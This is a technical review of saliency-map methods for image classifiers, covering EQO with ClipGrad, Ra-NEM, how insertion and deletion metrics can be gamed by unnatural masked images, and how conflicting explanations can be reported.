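| Smallest mask that reveals the pixel | Masks that reveal it | Score | Share of the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 1.0 | 10% |
| 30% | 4 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 50% | 3 | 0.6 | 20% |
| 70% | 2 | 0.4 | 20% |
| 90% | 1 | 0.2 | 20% |
| None | 0 | 0 | 10% |

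Averaging loses no information in this case. The pixels that score at least 0.6 are exactly those in the 50% mask, and other thresholds recover the other masks. Averaging maps from different methods does lose information, because many different sets of maps can have the same mean.

However, the ranking is coarse. On a 224 × 224 image, each 20% band contains about 10,000 pixels, which would all be tied if the masks contained only 0s and 1s. The continuous mask values break these ties, but the loss only evaluates the class score at the five levels, so it barely constrains the order within a band.

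An explanation takes about 500 optimisation steps in total, far fewer than the number of masks RISE uses, though each step also requires backpropagation through the network. EQO repeats this optimisation for every image, whereas *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) trains a network to produce the rankings.

### High insertion scores and poor deletion scores

Zhang and Mcmillan tested 1,000 images each from ImageNet and a set of bird photographs, and averaged the results over three runs. Without ClipGrad, EQO had the highest ImageNet insertion scores of all the methods, 0.729 on VGG16 and 0.849 on ResNet50. These scores aren't directly comparable with those of Petsiuk and colleagues, who started from a blurred image instead of a plain colour.

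The same maps did poorly on deletion, scoring 0.185 on VGG16 and 0.207 on ResNet50, where lower is better. ClipGrad's stricter rule gave 0.117 on VGG16. Insertion tests whether the top pixels are enough to produce the prediction on a plain background, while deletion tests whether the network needs them when the rest of the photograph is present. A pixel order can do well on insertion and badly on deletion if the photograph contains other evidence for the class, or if the pixels work only as a pattern against the plain background. The unconstrained maps also looked like scattered patches instead of connected regions.

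Insertion tests already show the network unfamiliar images. *Faithfulness Under the Distribution* criticises them for this and proposes filling the missing regions with a generative model. Optimising the curve directly makes the problem worse. With Grad-CAM or RISE, the partial images are a by-product of the map's ranking, whereas EQO searches among such images for the ones that give the highest class score.

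### Drawing objects on a black image

In their simplest test, Zhang and Mcmillan give EQO an all-black image and a target class. Nothing in the image supports any class, so a trustworthy method should fail to make the network predict the target. Unconstrained EQO succeeded in 92.8 to 100% of cases, depending on the network.

It could do this because the mask also determines where the reference shows through. For example, if the image is black and the reference is orange, a mask can produce any pattern in those two colours. The balloon-like oval in Petsiuk and colleagues' example arose by accident, but an optimiser can search for such shapes.

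Wagner and colleagues ran a related test, but they started from real photographs, which offer more colours and textures to work with. A black image leaves only the shapes of the mask, so success on black images shows that these shapes alone can be enough. It doesn't show how much of the insertion score on ordinary photographs comes from such shapes, since a photograph of a dog also contains real evidence for "dog".

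### Removing the channels behind the original prediction

Zhang and Mcmillan looked inside the network to find out what happens on ordinary photographs. Each layer of a convolutional network has many channels, each of which responds to some kind of pattern. A prediction may depend on only a few of them. In one example from Fong and colleagues, 25 of the 528 channels in a GoogLeNet layer were enough to reach the class score of the original image.

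The channel-removal probe works as follows:

1. Run the network on the original image and identify the channels that support its prediction.
2. Disable those channels.
3. Repeat the insertion test with the same saliency map.
4. Divide the new insertion score by the old one.

If the revealed pixels work through the channels that the network used originally, the score should fall sharply. The other methods kept 36 to 46% of their insertion score, while unconstrained EQO kept about 80%. On VGG16, 80% of unconstrained EQO's score of 0.729 would be about 0.58, still more than the 0.512 that EQO scored on the intact network with ClipGrad's stricter rule.

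As a control, Zhang and Mcmillan also disabled randomly chosen channels. Damaging a network almost anywhere can lower its outputs, so a fall in the score is informative only if it exceeds the fall from random damage.

They conclude that unconstrained EQO reroutes the prediction through other channels. So much of the score may also remain because insertion scores use probabilities, which level off near 1, so an image with an extremely strong class signal can lose much of that signal with little effect on its score. With two classes, halving a logit margin of 8 lowers the probability from 0.9997 to 0.98, a loss of about 2%, while halving a margin of 2 lowers it from 0.88 to 0.73, a loss of about 17%.

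The network's activations (the outputs of its internal units) suggest that this may be part of the explanation. In the last feature layer of VGG16, the mean squared difference from the original image's activations was 3.619 for unconstrained EQO and 1.173 for Integrated Gradients. But the cosine similarity, which ignores the strength of the activations, was slightly better for EQO, at 0.344 against 0.260. EQO's activations must therefore be unusually large, and a rough calculation from the reported averages suggests they are at least twice as strong as the original image's.

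In either case, the high insertion score doesn't show that the top pixels drove the original prediction. The distinction matters for fixing the method, because limiting the strength of activations might prevent the second problem but not the first.

### How ClipGrad filters the search

ClipGrad discourages both problems by keeping activations close to their original values. It changes only the gradients in the mask search, not the network's forward computation. Let $h_j$ be the activation of unit $j$ on the original image, $\tilde{h}_j$ its activation on the masked image, and $\gamma_j$ the gradient of the insertion loss with respect to $\tilde{h}_j$.

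Zhang and Mcmillan start by adding a second loss for departures from the original activations. It weights each unit by $|\gamma_j|$, so the units with most influence on the insertion loss count most:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{int}} = \sum_j |\gamma_j|\,|\tilde{h}_j - h_j|$$

If the weights $|\gamma_j|$ are held fixed, the combined gradient is

$$\tilde{\gamma}_j = \gamma_j + |\gamma_j|\,\text{sign}(\tilde{h}_j - h_j)$$

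The two terms have the same size, so they either double the gradient or cancel it. The factor of two can be absorbed into the step size, which leaves a rule called value matching that allows only steps that bring a unit closer to its original activation.

For example, suppose a unit's original activation was 2.0. If its activation on the masked image is 2.5, ClipGrad blocks gradients that would raise it and allows those that would lower it. If it is 1.5, ClipGrad does the reverse. Wagner and colleagues' filter instead blocks all gradients through a unit that has exceeded its limit, including those that would bring it back within the limit.

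One half of value matching blocks decreases below the original value, and the other blocks increases above it. Zhang and Mcmillan also tried each half alone. A looser binary rule, inactivated binary matching, only prevents increases in units that were inactive on the original image, so units that were active may become much stronger or weaker.

The table gives the percentage of all-black images on which each version produced the requested class. Lower is better.

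| Rule | AlexNet | VGG16 | ResNet50 | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 92.8 | 94.7 | 97.1 | 97.9 |
| Block decreases only | 93.8 | 95.2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Block increases only | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Binary rule | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Value matching | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

Blocking decreases alone didn't help on AlexNet or VGG16, presumably because creating a new object mainly requires switching units on. It worked on the other two networks, whose layers branch. In the December 2025 version, Zhang and Mcmillan attributed this to branches and skip connections, which carry a signal past some of the layers. They later tested ConvNeXt-Tiny, which also has skip connections, and the rule failed on 20.7% of the images. In the latest version, they say the outcome depends on the whole design of a network's blocks.

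The near-zero rates in the last three rows follow fairly directly from the rules, which stop the optimiser from raising units above their "original" activations or switching on inactive ones. In this test, the original activations are those a black image produces. The results show that the filter works as intended, but they are weak evidence that ClipGrad's maps are accurate for real photographs.

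### What ClipGrad restores and what it costs

The next table compares activations in the last feature layer with those from the original image. A smaller squared difference and a higher cosine similarity mean a closer match.

| Method | VGG16 squared difference | VGG16 cosine | ResNet50 squared difference | ResNet50 cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.573 | 0.640 | 0.495 | 0.708 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 0.671 | 0.583 | 0.577 | 0.661 |
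| RISE | 0.731 | 0.561 | 0.588 | 0.654 |
| EQO, no filter | 3.619 | 0.344 | 1.494 | 0.592 |
| EQO, binary rule | 0.629 | 0.658 | 0.415 | 0.757 |
| EQO, value matching | 0.545 | 0.688 | 0.412 | 0.758 |

Value matching reduced the squared difference on VGG16 by a factor of 6.6 and gave a closer match than Grad-CAM++. This result is partly circular, as with the weights that Decker and colleagues optimised, because ClipGrad's rule comes from a loss on the same differences. The match is also far from perfect, because a mostly hidden photograph can't produce the same activations as a complete one and the filter only restricts the direction of each step.

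On VGG16, value matching lowered the insertion score by about 30%, from 0.729 to 0.512. With 1,000 images, the standard error is probably about 0.01, so the difference is far too large to be chance. The binary rule keeps more of the insertion score, and Zhang and Mcmillan recommend it when sensitivity of the output matters most. They recommend value matching as the default because it was the most consistent across networks.

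ClipGrad clearly lowers the insertion score compared with EQO's unconstrained maps, although at least part of the lost score came from responses that the original image doesn't produce. The December 2025 version claimed that staying close to the network's original activations required no sacrifice in insertion or deletion scores, but that claim was based on a comparison with other attribution methods.

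Zhang and Mcmillan also describe the maps more cautiously in the latest version. In December they called the constrained maps coherent and free of artefacts. They now say that ClipGrad reduces large-scale fragmentation in the examples shown, but that a fine pixel texture remains.

They note that the binary rule resembles guided backpropagation, which failed Adebayo and colleagues' randomisation test, so the same test is especially important for the binary rule. The December version includes this test for VGG16 with the binary rule, on one photograph of a sea lion. The map gradually lost its focus on the animal as more layers became random, though edges persisted longer. The result is encouraging, but a rank correlation over many images is needed to show how much the maps usually change.

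### Which parts of the method matter

Zhang and Mcmillan varied the design on VGG16 with value matching in place.

| Setting | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Squared difference of activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five levels, filter in all layers | 0.512 | 0.117 | 0.545 |
| Three levels | 0.509 | 0.107 | 0.568 |
| Nine levels | 0.532 | 0.125 | 0.547 |
| Plain area penalty, best weight | 0.464 | 0.147 | 0.576 |
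| No area limit | 0.127 | 0.156 | 1.118 |
| Filter in layers 1–4 only | 0.550 | 0.114 | 0.610 |
| Filter in layers 1–16 only | 0.525 | 0.113 | 0.559 |
| Filter in layers 16–30 only | 0.430 | 0.069 | 0.717 |

The number of levels made little difference. Using nine levels instead of five raised the insertion score by 0.020, but it took almost twice the computation and made the deletion score slightly worse. Three levels did nearly as well as five, so the exact spacing of the masks can't explain much of EQO's performance.

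The plain area penalty replaces the five targets with a single mask and a penalty for every pixel it reveals. Its insertion score was 0.464 with the best of three weights, 0.328 with a weight ten times larger and 0.213 with one ten times smaller. EQO scored 0.048 higher than the best setting. The same sensitivity to the weight led Fong and colleagues to fix the area in 2019. The December version describes the plain penalty as an approximation to methods such as Extremal Perturbation, but Extremal Perturbation, like EQO, uses area targets. A closer comparison would run Extremal Perturbation with the same five areas and the same ClipGrad rule.

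Without any area limit, insertion fell to 0.127. A mask can then reveal almost everything and still get a high class score, so nothing forces the search to separate important pixels from unimportant ones. The penalty also has to be strong enough. Results were stable for $\beta$ between 0.1 and 1, but insertion fell to 0.339 at $\beta = 0.001$.

Zhang and Mcmillan also tried optimising the deletion curve directly, again with value matching. The maps did badly on insertion and, surprisingly, on deletion too. This is likely because a good deletion order has to weaken the units that support the class, while value matching blocks attempts to push a unit below its original activation. The poor results may therefore be due more to combining deletion with value matching than to deletion as an objective. Using exact 0-or-1 masks during the search also lowered insertion scores and made activations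 match less well.

The filter mattered most in the early layers. Limiting it to the first four gave the highest insertion score in the table, while limiting it to the later ones led to diffuse maps and a worse match. Changes in early layers affect every layer after them, and a filter that starts halfway through the network cannot prevent those changes. The late-only filter had by far the best deletion score, 0.069, despite its poor insertion score, so choosing settings by deletion alone would have selected the version with some of the worst-looking maps.

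### Reruns, retrained models and other networks

EQO chooses its reference colour at random, so two runs on the same image and network can give different maps. Zhang and Mcmillan repeated the search on 100 images with different random references and found average overlaps of 0.842 to 0.913 between runs. These overlaps are high, but larger regions overlap more by chance, as with top-$k$ overlap.

These reruns all use one trained network, so they don't show whether retrained networks would give similar maps. Woerl and colleagues found large differences between retrained networks for most attribution methods, and EQO is freer than most to fit the details of one network. To test this, one could train several networks by the same recipe, run EQO on each with the same reference colour, and compare the overlap between their maps with the overlap between runs on one network. If runs on one network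 overlap by about 0.85, an overlap of 0.80 between networks would suggest that retraining adds little variation, while an overlap of 0.40 would suggest that the networks rely on different pixels.

The December version covered only convolutional networks and left vision transformers for future work. The latest version adds one. Unconstrained EQO again produced requested classes from black images, and it shifted the transformer's attention away from the original pattern. ClipGrad reduced both effects. A transformer has no convolutional channels, so Zhang and Mcmillan intervened on its tokens, each of which represents a patch of the image. They acknowledge that their tests separate constrained from unconstrained maps less clearly on this network than on the convolutional ones.

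They also treat similar activations as only a proxy for the network performing the same computation. A small change in activations can sometimes change what the network represents, and a large change may not affect the output. The channel-removal probe is a more direct check, but it depends on identifying the right channels. EQO with ClipGrad also needs access to the network's gradients and internal activations, so unlike RISE, it can't explain a model that a user can only query.

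## Training a network to rank pixels by the insertion curve

EQO runs a new search for every image. A second network can instead learn to produce the ranking, so that a new map takes only one pass. In *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, Møller, Ibragimov and Igel do this with Ra-NEM, short for "ranking neural explanation masks". The classifier stays fixed, and the second network, called the explainer, takes the classifier's internal activations for an image and scores every pixel. Møller and colleagues trained the explainer on 10,000 ImageNet photographs to maximise the insertion scores of its rankings, without using maps from other methods.

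### The insertion score as an average over random k

Write $T_k(a)$ for the $k$ highest-scoring pixels in map $a$, and $x_T$ for the image with only the pixels in $T$ visible. With $d$ pixels, the insertion score is

$$\frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} f_c\big(x_{T_k(a)}\big) = \mathbb{E}_k\Big[f_c\big(x_{T_k(a)}\big)\Big]$$

where $k$ is a random number from 1 to $d$, each equally likely. To raise the score, one can therefore pick a random $k$, reveal the top $k$ pixels and adjust the ranking so that the classifier becomes more confident. The complete curve would take 50,176 runs of the classifier for a single 224 × 224 image.

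An average over $n$ random values of $k$ estimates the area without bias. Møller and colleagues bound its error using a result on sampling without replacement. For probabilities, which can differ by at most 1, the bound gives

$$P\big(|\text{estimate} - \text{insertion}| > t\big) \le 2\exp\!\left(\frac{-2nt^2}{1-(n-1)/d}\right)$$

This bound requires about 185 values of $k$ to guarantee an estimate within 0.1 of the truth with 95% confidence. Ra-NEM uses six, for which the bound exceeds 1 and gives no guarantee. Training can still work because the errors average out over many images. The paper's settings also describe a better sampling scheme than the theorem assumes, with one $k$ drawn from each of six equal ranges. With this scheme, the estimate is off by at most about 0.17 if the curve never falls.

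Training with more values of $k$ per image improved the results but took longer. On ResNet50, insertion minus deletion was 0.520 with one value per image, 0.607 with six and 0.617 with eight. Training took 252, 700 and 967 seconds respectively.

### Making the selection trainable

Like the insertion score itself, the choice of the top $k$ pixels changes only in jumps, so it gives the explainer no useful gradient. Ra-NEM handles this as follows:

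1. Add random noise $g_i = -\ln(-\ln u_i)$ to each pixel's score $a_i$, where $u_i$ is a random number between 0 and 1. This is called Gumbel noise.
2. Reveal the $k$ pixels with the highest noisy scores, and fill the rest with the reference.
3. Measure the probability of the class that the classifier predicted for the original image.
4. When computing the gradient, treat each pixel's mask value as the smooth function $\text{sigmoid}(a_i + g_i - s)$, where $s$ is the noisy score at the cut-off.

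The first two steps are equivalent to drawing $k$ pixels one at a time without replacement, with probabilities proportional to $e^{a_i}$. For two pixels with scores of 2 and 0 and $k = 1$, the first is drawn 88% of the time, so the explainer occasionally learns what happens when the other pixel is visible instead. The last step concentrates learning on pixels near the cut-off, because the slope of the sigmoid is 0.25 at the cut-off and below 0.007 five units away.

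The masks contain only 0s and 1s, whereas EQO's vary continuously. Møller and colleagues suggest that binary masks would suit text, where partly hiding a word has no clear meaning, but they tested only images.

*Learn to Rank*, by Schinagl and colleagues, also trains an explainer, but its smooth version of sorting needs a matrix with an entry for every combination of item and rank. For single pixels, that would be 2.5 billion entries. The explainer therefore learns from rankings of grid cells, with grids from 7 × 7 to 28 × 28. Schinagl and colleagues also chose cells because training on single pixels could exploit fine artefacts that fool the classifier, and they penalise isolated peaks. Ra-NEM ranks single pixels and has no such penalty.

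### When one order can't be best at every size

A user might hope that the top $n$ pixels of an optimised map are the best possible set of $n$ pixels. Møller and colleagues prove this under an assumption they call monotonicity. If $T_n^*$ is the set of $n$ features that gives the highest class score, then

$$T_n^* \subset T_{n+1}^* \quad\text{for every } n$$

The three-region example in the previous section breaks this assumption, and an interaction between just two features is enough to break it. Suppose a model computes $0.3a + 0.7bc$, where each feature is 1 if visible and 0 if hidden. The best single feature is $a$, but the best pair is $b$ and $c$, neither of which raises the output alone. The order $a, b, c$ has an insertion score of 0.53 and the order $b, c, a$ has 0.57, so the optimised map again ranks the best single feature last.

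With $0.4a + 0.6bc$, the best sets are the same, but starting with $a$ scores 0.60 and starting with the best pair scores 0.53, so the optimised map starts with $a$ and gets the best pair wrong. The insertion score thus determines which set sizes the map gets right, and the map doesn't show that there was a trade-off.

Møller and colleagues accept that monotonicity is unrealistic for many models. They point out that Ra-NEM can still be trained without it, but the guarantee about the best $n$ pixels no longer holds. They also argue that any single map implicitly assumes monotonicity, but the one order that a map imposes on the pixels can be a compromise, as it is here.

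### Results on four networks

The tests used 1,000 other ImageNet images and four classifiers. The table gives the insertion score, which starts from a blurred image, minus the deletion score, which ends at a black image. Higher is better. NEMt is an earlier explainer from the same line of work, and IBA finds important regions by adding noise inside the classifier.

| Method | ResNet50 | ConvNeXt | VGG16 | ViT |
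|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ra-NEM | 0.607 | 0.468 | 0.395 | 0.506 |
| NEMt | 0.505 | 0.440 | 0.304 | 0.443 |
| RISE | 0.568 | 0.253 | 0.532 | 0.336 |
| IBA | 0.531 | 0.311 | 0.522 | – |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.484 | 0.321 | 0.502 | 0.254 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.397 | 0.332 | 0.313 | 0.456 |

Ra-NEM had the highest score on three networks and the best average, 0.494. On VGG16 it came fifth of nine, well behind RISE. Møller and colleagues suggest that Ra-NEM sometimes highlights the wrong area because it predicts the map instead of optimising it for each image.

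Some of the leads are small. The paper's text gives a lead of 0.095 over NEMt on ConvNeXt, but the scores in its table differ by 0.028. On ResNet50, five repeated training runs scored between 0.581 and 0.602, all below the main result of 0.607. Their average of 0.591 is 0.023 above RISE.

Ra-NEM had the lowest (best) mean average sensitivity, 0.152, measured on 100 images. IBA's mean was 0.189, but it covered only the three convolutional networks. Ra-NEM's mean on those three was 0.184, so the two methods were about equally stable there.

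Ra-NEM's clearest advantage is speed. It took about 0.004 seconds per image, compared with 12.8 for RISE and 0.09 for Integrated Gradients. On ResNet50, training took 700 seconds, and Ra-NEM's total time including training falls below that of RISE after about 76 images.

### Earlier methods that optimised the curves

Møller and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, no earlier method had optimised the insertion or deletion curve directly. EQO, which Zhang and Mcmillan posted in September 2025, optimises the insertion curve directly, and *Learn to Rank* had trained an explainer on both curves by April 2026.

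The idea appeared earlier in *Metric-Driven Attributions for Vision Transformers* (Walker, Jha and Ewetz, 2025), which builds the ranking one image patch at a time. Starting from a blurred image, it repeatedly reveals the patch that gives the highest class probability, until that probability reaches 90% of its value on the original image. It then orders the remaining patches by their effect on deletion. In the $0.3a + 0.7bc$ example, this search would choose $a$ first and miss the best order. Ra-NEM can find that order because it is rewarded for revealing $b$ and $c$ together when its random $k$ is 2.

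For text, *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) searched for explanations that did best on average with 5, 10, 20 or 50% of the tokens kept, which is close to optimising four points on an insertion curve. *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (2022) used beam search, which builds several candidate rankings in parallel. Even with one candidate, it scored better than LIME and ran more than ten times faster. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) made the insertion and deletion scores differentiable, but used them to train the predictor so that its explanations would score better.

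Ra-NEM's contribution is therefore narrower than the paper suggests. The method combines random values of $k$ with Gumbel noise to train a fast explainer that ranks single pixels.

### Dependence on the reference

During training, Ra-NEM fills the hidden pixels with black, a blur or random noise, chosen at random. Møller and colleagues scored it on ConvNeXt with each of the three fills. It beat RISE and Integrated Gradients every time, but its score ranged from 0.261 with blur to 0.466 with black. Since training used all three fills, this test doesn't show how Ra-NEM would score with a different fill.

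In a more informative experiment from the paper, an explainer trained only with noise scored 0.465 on the usual test, which uses blur and black, and one trained with all three references scored 0.468. The ranking therefore carried over to two references not used in the first explainer's training. This is good evidence against overfitting to one particular reference, though all three are artificial.

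ROAD replaces pixels with a noisy average of their neighbours, which is a more natural fill. Rong and colleagues trained a small network to detect replaced pixels, and it made almost no mistakes with a fixed colour but many more with ROAD's fill. Schinagl and colleagues report ROAD scores for 5,000 ImageNet images and a vision transformer, but Møller and colleagues don't report any. The ROAD figure in the table is the score when the least important pixels are removed first minus the score when the most important are removed first. TIS and ViT-CX hide parts of the image and don't optimise either curve.

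| Method | Insertion minus deletion | ROAD difference |
|---|---|---|
| Learn to Rank | 0.716 | 0.555 |
| Walker and colleagues | 0.624 | 0.498 |
| TIS | 0.565 | 0.543 |
| ViT-CX | 0.486 | 0.463 |

*Learn to Rank* led TIS by 0.151 on the curves that it optimises, but by only 0.012 on ROAD. The method of Walker and colleagues was 0.059 ahead of TIS on the curves and 0.045 behind on ROAD. A difference in scale is unlikely to explain these changes, because the gap between TIS and ViT-CX was 0.08 on both measures. Much of the gain from optimising the curves seems to depend on how the test fills the missing pixels. ROAD is also imperfect, since Song and colleagues found that it still gives higher scores to certain mask shapes, but it would be an easy test to run on Ra-NEM.

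### Half-erased images

Insertion and deletion also rely on the classifier's response to images unlike any in its training data. *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs* (Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper, 2024) tested whether the scores at least separate useless maps from useful ones. It compared saliency maps with random noise and an edge detector on 15 combinations of dataset and convolutional network. A sound score should rank the noise last and the edge detector second to last.

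| Test | Noise came last | Edge detector came second to last |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 2 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| Insertion from black | 11 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| Insertion from blur | 12 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
| Their own test | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |

On average, random noise had a better deletion score (0.302) than Grad-CAM (0.310). This is probably because black dots scattered over a photograph ruin its texture everywhere, so the classifier fails whether or not the dots cover anything important. Insertion from a blur separated the two much better, with scores of 0.528 for noise and 0.786 for Grad-CAM.

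Their own test makes much smaller changes. It shifts every pixel by one brightness level out of 255, in the direction that most increases the classifier's error:

$$\delta = \frac{1}{255}\,\text{sign}\!\left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial x}\right)$$

where $L$ is the loss. It then undoes the shifts in the order given by the map and measures how quickly the class probability recovers. The probability rose or held steady in 97% of steps, compared with 65 to 67% for the two insertion tests. Nieradzik and colleagues treat falls in the curve as a sign of unnatural images, though a curve can also fall because the newly revealed pixels support another class.

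This test is also biased, in this case towards gradient maps. For such small changes, undoing the shift at pixel $i$ reduces the loss by roughly $|\partial L/\partial x_i|/255$, so the best order is close to ranking pixels by absolute gradient. Consistent with this, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient came first and second on average. The test avoids strange images, but it measures sensitivity to tiny changes rather than how much the classifier depends on the content of a region.

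None of the experiments on Ra-NEM addresses the problem of unnatural images. Training with three references makes the explainer less dependent on any one of them, but most of the training images are still partly erased. EQO learned to exploit the classifier even though its random background colour changes at every optimisation step.

### Conflict between insertion and deletion

Møller and colleagues argue that using both the insertion and deletion curves reduces the weaknesses of each. But their derivation treats deletion as the reverse of insertion, which holds only if deletion removes the least important pixels first. The usual deletion score removes the most important pixels first. Ra-NEM's training never does this, because it always reveals the top pixels, whichever reference it uses.

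The difference matters when an image contains duplicate evidence. Suppose either A or B is enough for the prediction and C is irrelevant. The orders A, B, C and A, C, B are equally good for insertion because both start with A. For deletion, A, B, C is better because the prediction disappears after two removals instead of three. The Gumbel noise may help Ra-NEM find this order. When the noise drops A, revealing B preserves the prediction and revealing C doesn't, so B's score rises.

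One result suggests that the rankings do work for deletion. Møller and colleagues measured how much of the image they had to black out, starting with the top-ranked pixels, before the predicted class changed. It took 16.8% with Ra-NEM and 24.2% with RISE on ResNet50, and 21.2% and 43.8% on ConvNeXt.

But they report only the difference between the insertion and deletion scores, so a reader can't tell whether a method with a high insertion score also has a poor deletion score. Without ClipGrad, EQO's insertion score on ResNet50 was 0.642 higher than its deletion score. This was the largest difference of any method in Zhang and Mcmillan's comparison, even though EQO's deletion score was the worst. A benchmark based on the difference would therefore have ranked EQO first, although it exploits the classifier.

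### Whether the map describes the classifier

The only check that Ra-NEM's maps depend on the classifier is a version of Adebayo and colleagues' randomisation test. The rank correlations between the maps before and after randomisation were 0.091 on ResNet50, −0.096 on ConvNeXt, 0.182 on VGG16 and 0.029 on the ViT. The paper's average of 0.051 is low partly because the negative value offsets the positive ones, but the mean absolute correlation is still only about 0.10.

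The test can't establish Møller and colleagues' conclusion that the explainer hasn't learned a shortcut such as outlining the main object. The explainer takes the classifier's activations as input, and randomising the weights turns those activations into nonsense, so an explainer trained only to outline objects would also produce a very different map. One could check this by training an identical network to outline objects and giving it the same test.

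Schinagl and colleagues tested their own explainer by retraining a vision transformer on photographs in which every image of sunglasses contained a small white circle. The transformer learned to use the circle, but the explainer, which had been trained on the original transformer, still highlighted ordinary features of the image. It highlighted the circle only after a few steps of optimisation against the new transformer. Their explainer processes the image through a separate network, whereas Ra-NEM's uses the classifier's own activations and so may respond to such a change sooner, but nobody has tested this.

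Møller and colleagues also didn't check whether the revealed pixels produce the prediction through the same internal computation as the full photograph. Zhang and Mcmillan check for this problem with an all-black test and a channel-removal probe, which needs only the classifier and a finished map. Ra-NEM may be less prone to the problem than EQO, because one explainer has to work for all images and can't tailor a pattern to each. The optional refinement in *Learn to Rank* weakens this protection by optimising the explainer for a single image. Three refinement steps raised the insertion score from 0.611 to 0.649, and the gain could come from better evidence or from patterns that exploit the classifier.

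## Reporting disagreement instead of averaging it

The methods in the earlier sections all produce a single map. An alternative is to show readers where the base maps agree and where they conflict, without resolving the conflicts.

### How practitioners choose between conflicting explanations

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at technology and financial companies in the United States. Twenty-two said they almost always use several methods to explain the same prediction, and 21 said the methods often disagree. Most judged disagreement by the top features, their order and whether each one counted for or against the prediction. All but one thought the raw scores of different methods aren't comparable.

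Measurements on real models confirmed that disagreement is common, though its extent depends on the measure. For a neural network trained on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants and their predicted risk of reoffending, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for some defendants. For a network that classified news articles, most pairs of methods gave the same position to fewer than 10% of the top 11 words. This measure is very strict, because one new word at the top of a list shifts the others down, so that no position matches even though the two lists still share 10 of their 11 words.

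In a second study, 25 researchers and engineers saw pairs of explanations of COMPAS predictions. When they thought a pair disagreed, they chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time and gradient-times-input only 7.0% of the time. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's general reputation, such as its theory or how recently it was published, and another third how well the explanation matched their intuition. Relying on intuition is risky because people often use explanations to find out whether a model is doing something unexpected. One participant noticed that gradient-times-input gave weight only to sensitive features such as age and race, so anyone who rejected that explanation as implausible might have missed a real bias.

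Krishna and colleagues report that 86% of practitioners either resolve disagreements with arbitrary rules or don't know how to resolve them. The figure comes from only 14 people, of whom seven had personal rules, five had no approach and two suggested measuring faithfulness.

### Why accurate methods can disagree

Methods can disagree even when none of them is noisy. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, showed that eight common methods all approximate the model with a linear one, but over different neighbourhoods of the input. The plain gradient uses tiny changes to the input, and SmoothGrad adds random noise of a chosen size. Integrated Gradients scales the whole input up from zero, while LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion switch features on and off.

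Suppose a model computes $\min(a, 1) + 0.2b$, with $a = 3$ and $b = 1$. The gradient is (0, 0.2), because a small change in $a$ has no effect. Occlusion with zero gives (1, 0.2), because removing $a$ lowers the output by 1. Both maps are correct, but they rank the features in opposite orders. Their average, (0.5, 0.2), gives $a$ a score that matches neither the effect of a small change nor that of removal.

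Han and colleagues also proved a "no free lunch" theorem. If the model is more complex than the explanation, an explanation that fits one neighbourhood well must fit another badly. For a linear model, the gradient and SmoothGrad return the weights, while the other methods return the weights multiplied by the input. This fits Krishna and colleagues' results on COMPAS, where the gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad and gradient-times-input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients, but methods from different pairs mostly disagreed.

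A faithfulness test can't settle such a disagreement neutrally, because its ranking of methods can depend on the reference, as Picard and colleagues found. Han and colleagues explained a network that predicts life expectancy and altered the features each method ranked lowest. LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion and Integrated Gradients did best when the researchers set those features to zero, but the gradient and SmoothGrad did best when they added noise.

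This theory supports using a single map chosen for a particular question instead of averaging several. Someone who wants to know what would happen if parts of an image were missing should use a removal-based method. But the theory doesn't cover Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation or DeepLift, so it can't explain why they disagree with other methods.

Sarpong and Commey propose a check to carry out before reporting that two methods disagree:

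1. Confirm that both explain the same output and score the same units, such as pixels or patches.
2. Compare their references and how they treat missing features.
3. Run each method with a larger computing budget to estimate its approximation error.
4. Report a substantive disagreement only if these factors can't account for the difference.

### Showing a low and a high percentile

In *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks*, Bykov, Höhne and colleagues (2021) take per-pixel percentiles across the maps that one method produces for many networks. They get these networks by repeatedly drawing weights from a Bayesian neural network, which has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed set. They compute a map for each draw and show the 5th and 95th percentiles at each pixel as two separate maps.

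A pixel is bright in the 5th-percentile map only if about 95% of the sampled networks score it highly, whereas high scores from about 5% of them are enough in the 95th-percentile map. For a photograph of a cat, the 5th-percentile map highlighted only the eyes and nose, while the 95th-percentile map also included the whiskers. A reader can therefore tell which evidence nearly all the networks use and which only some use.

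An ordinary network trained with dropout, which randomly switches off units, can supply the samples if dropout stays on while the maps are computed. These samples are all variants of one trained network, so they may differ less than retrained models would.

Bykov and colleagues tested the maps on handwritten digits placed over random photographs, where only the digit should matter. The table gives results for 100 separately trained networks. AUC is the probability that a random pixel on the digit scores higher than a random pixel in the background, so 0.5 is chance.

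| Map | Share of positive scores on the digit | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | 1.000 | 0.156 |
| Average | 0.936 | 0.497 |
| 95th percentile | 0.774 | 0.877 |

The low map almost never highlighted the background, and the high map covered more of the digit. The AUC figures are nearly symmetric around 0.5, probably because scores on the digit varied widely in both directions between networks while scores in the background stayed near zero. The 95th percentile would then rank digit pixels high and the 5th percentile low, while the average couldn't separate them from the background. The useful information would be in the spread across networks, as with VarGrad.

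Requiring near-unanimity can also produce an empty map. With another way of sampling weights, the share of the low map's positive scores that fell on the digit averaged 0.78, with a standard deviation of 0.41. Scores of 1 for 78% of the images and 0 for the rest would give roughly the same figures, so many of the low maps probably had no positive pixels.

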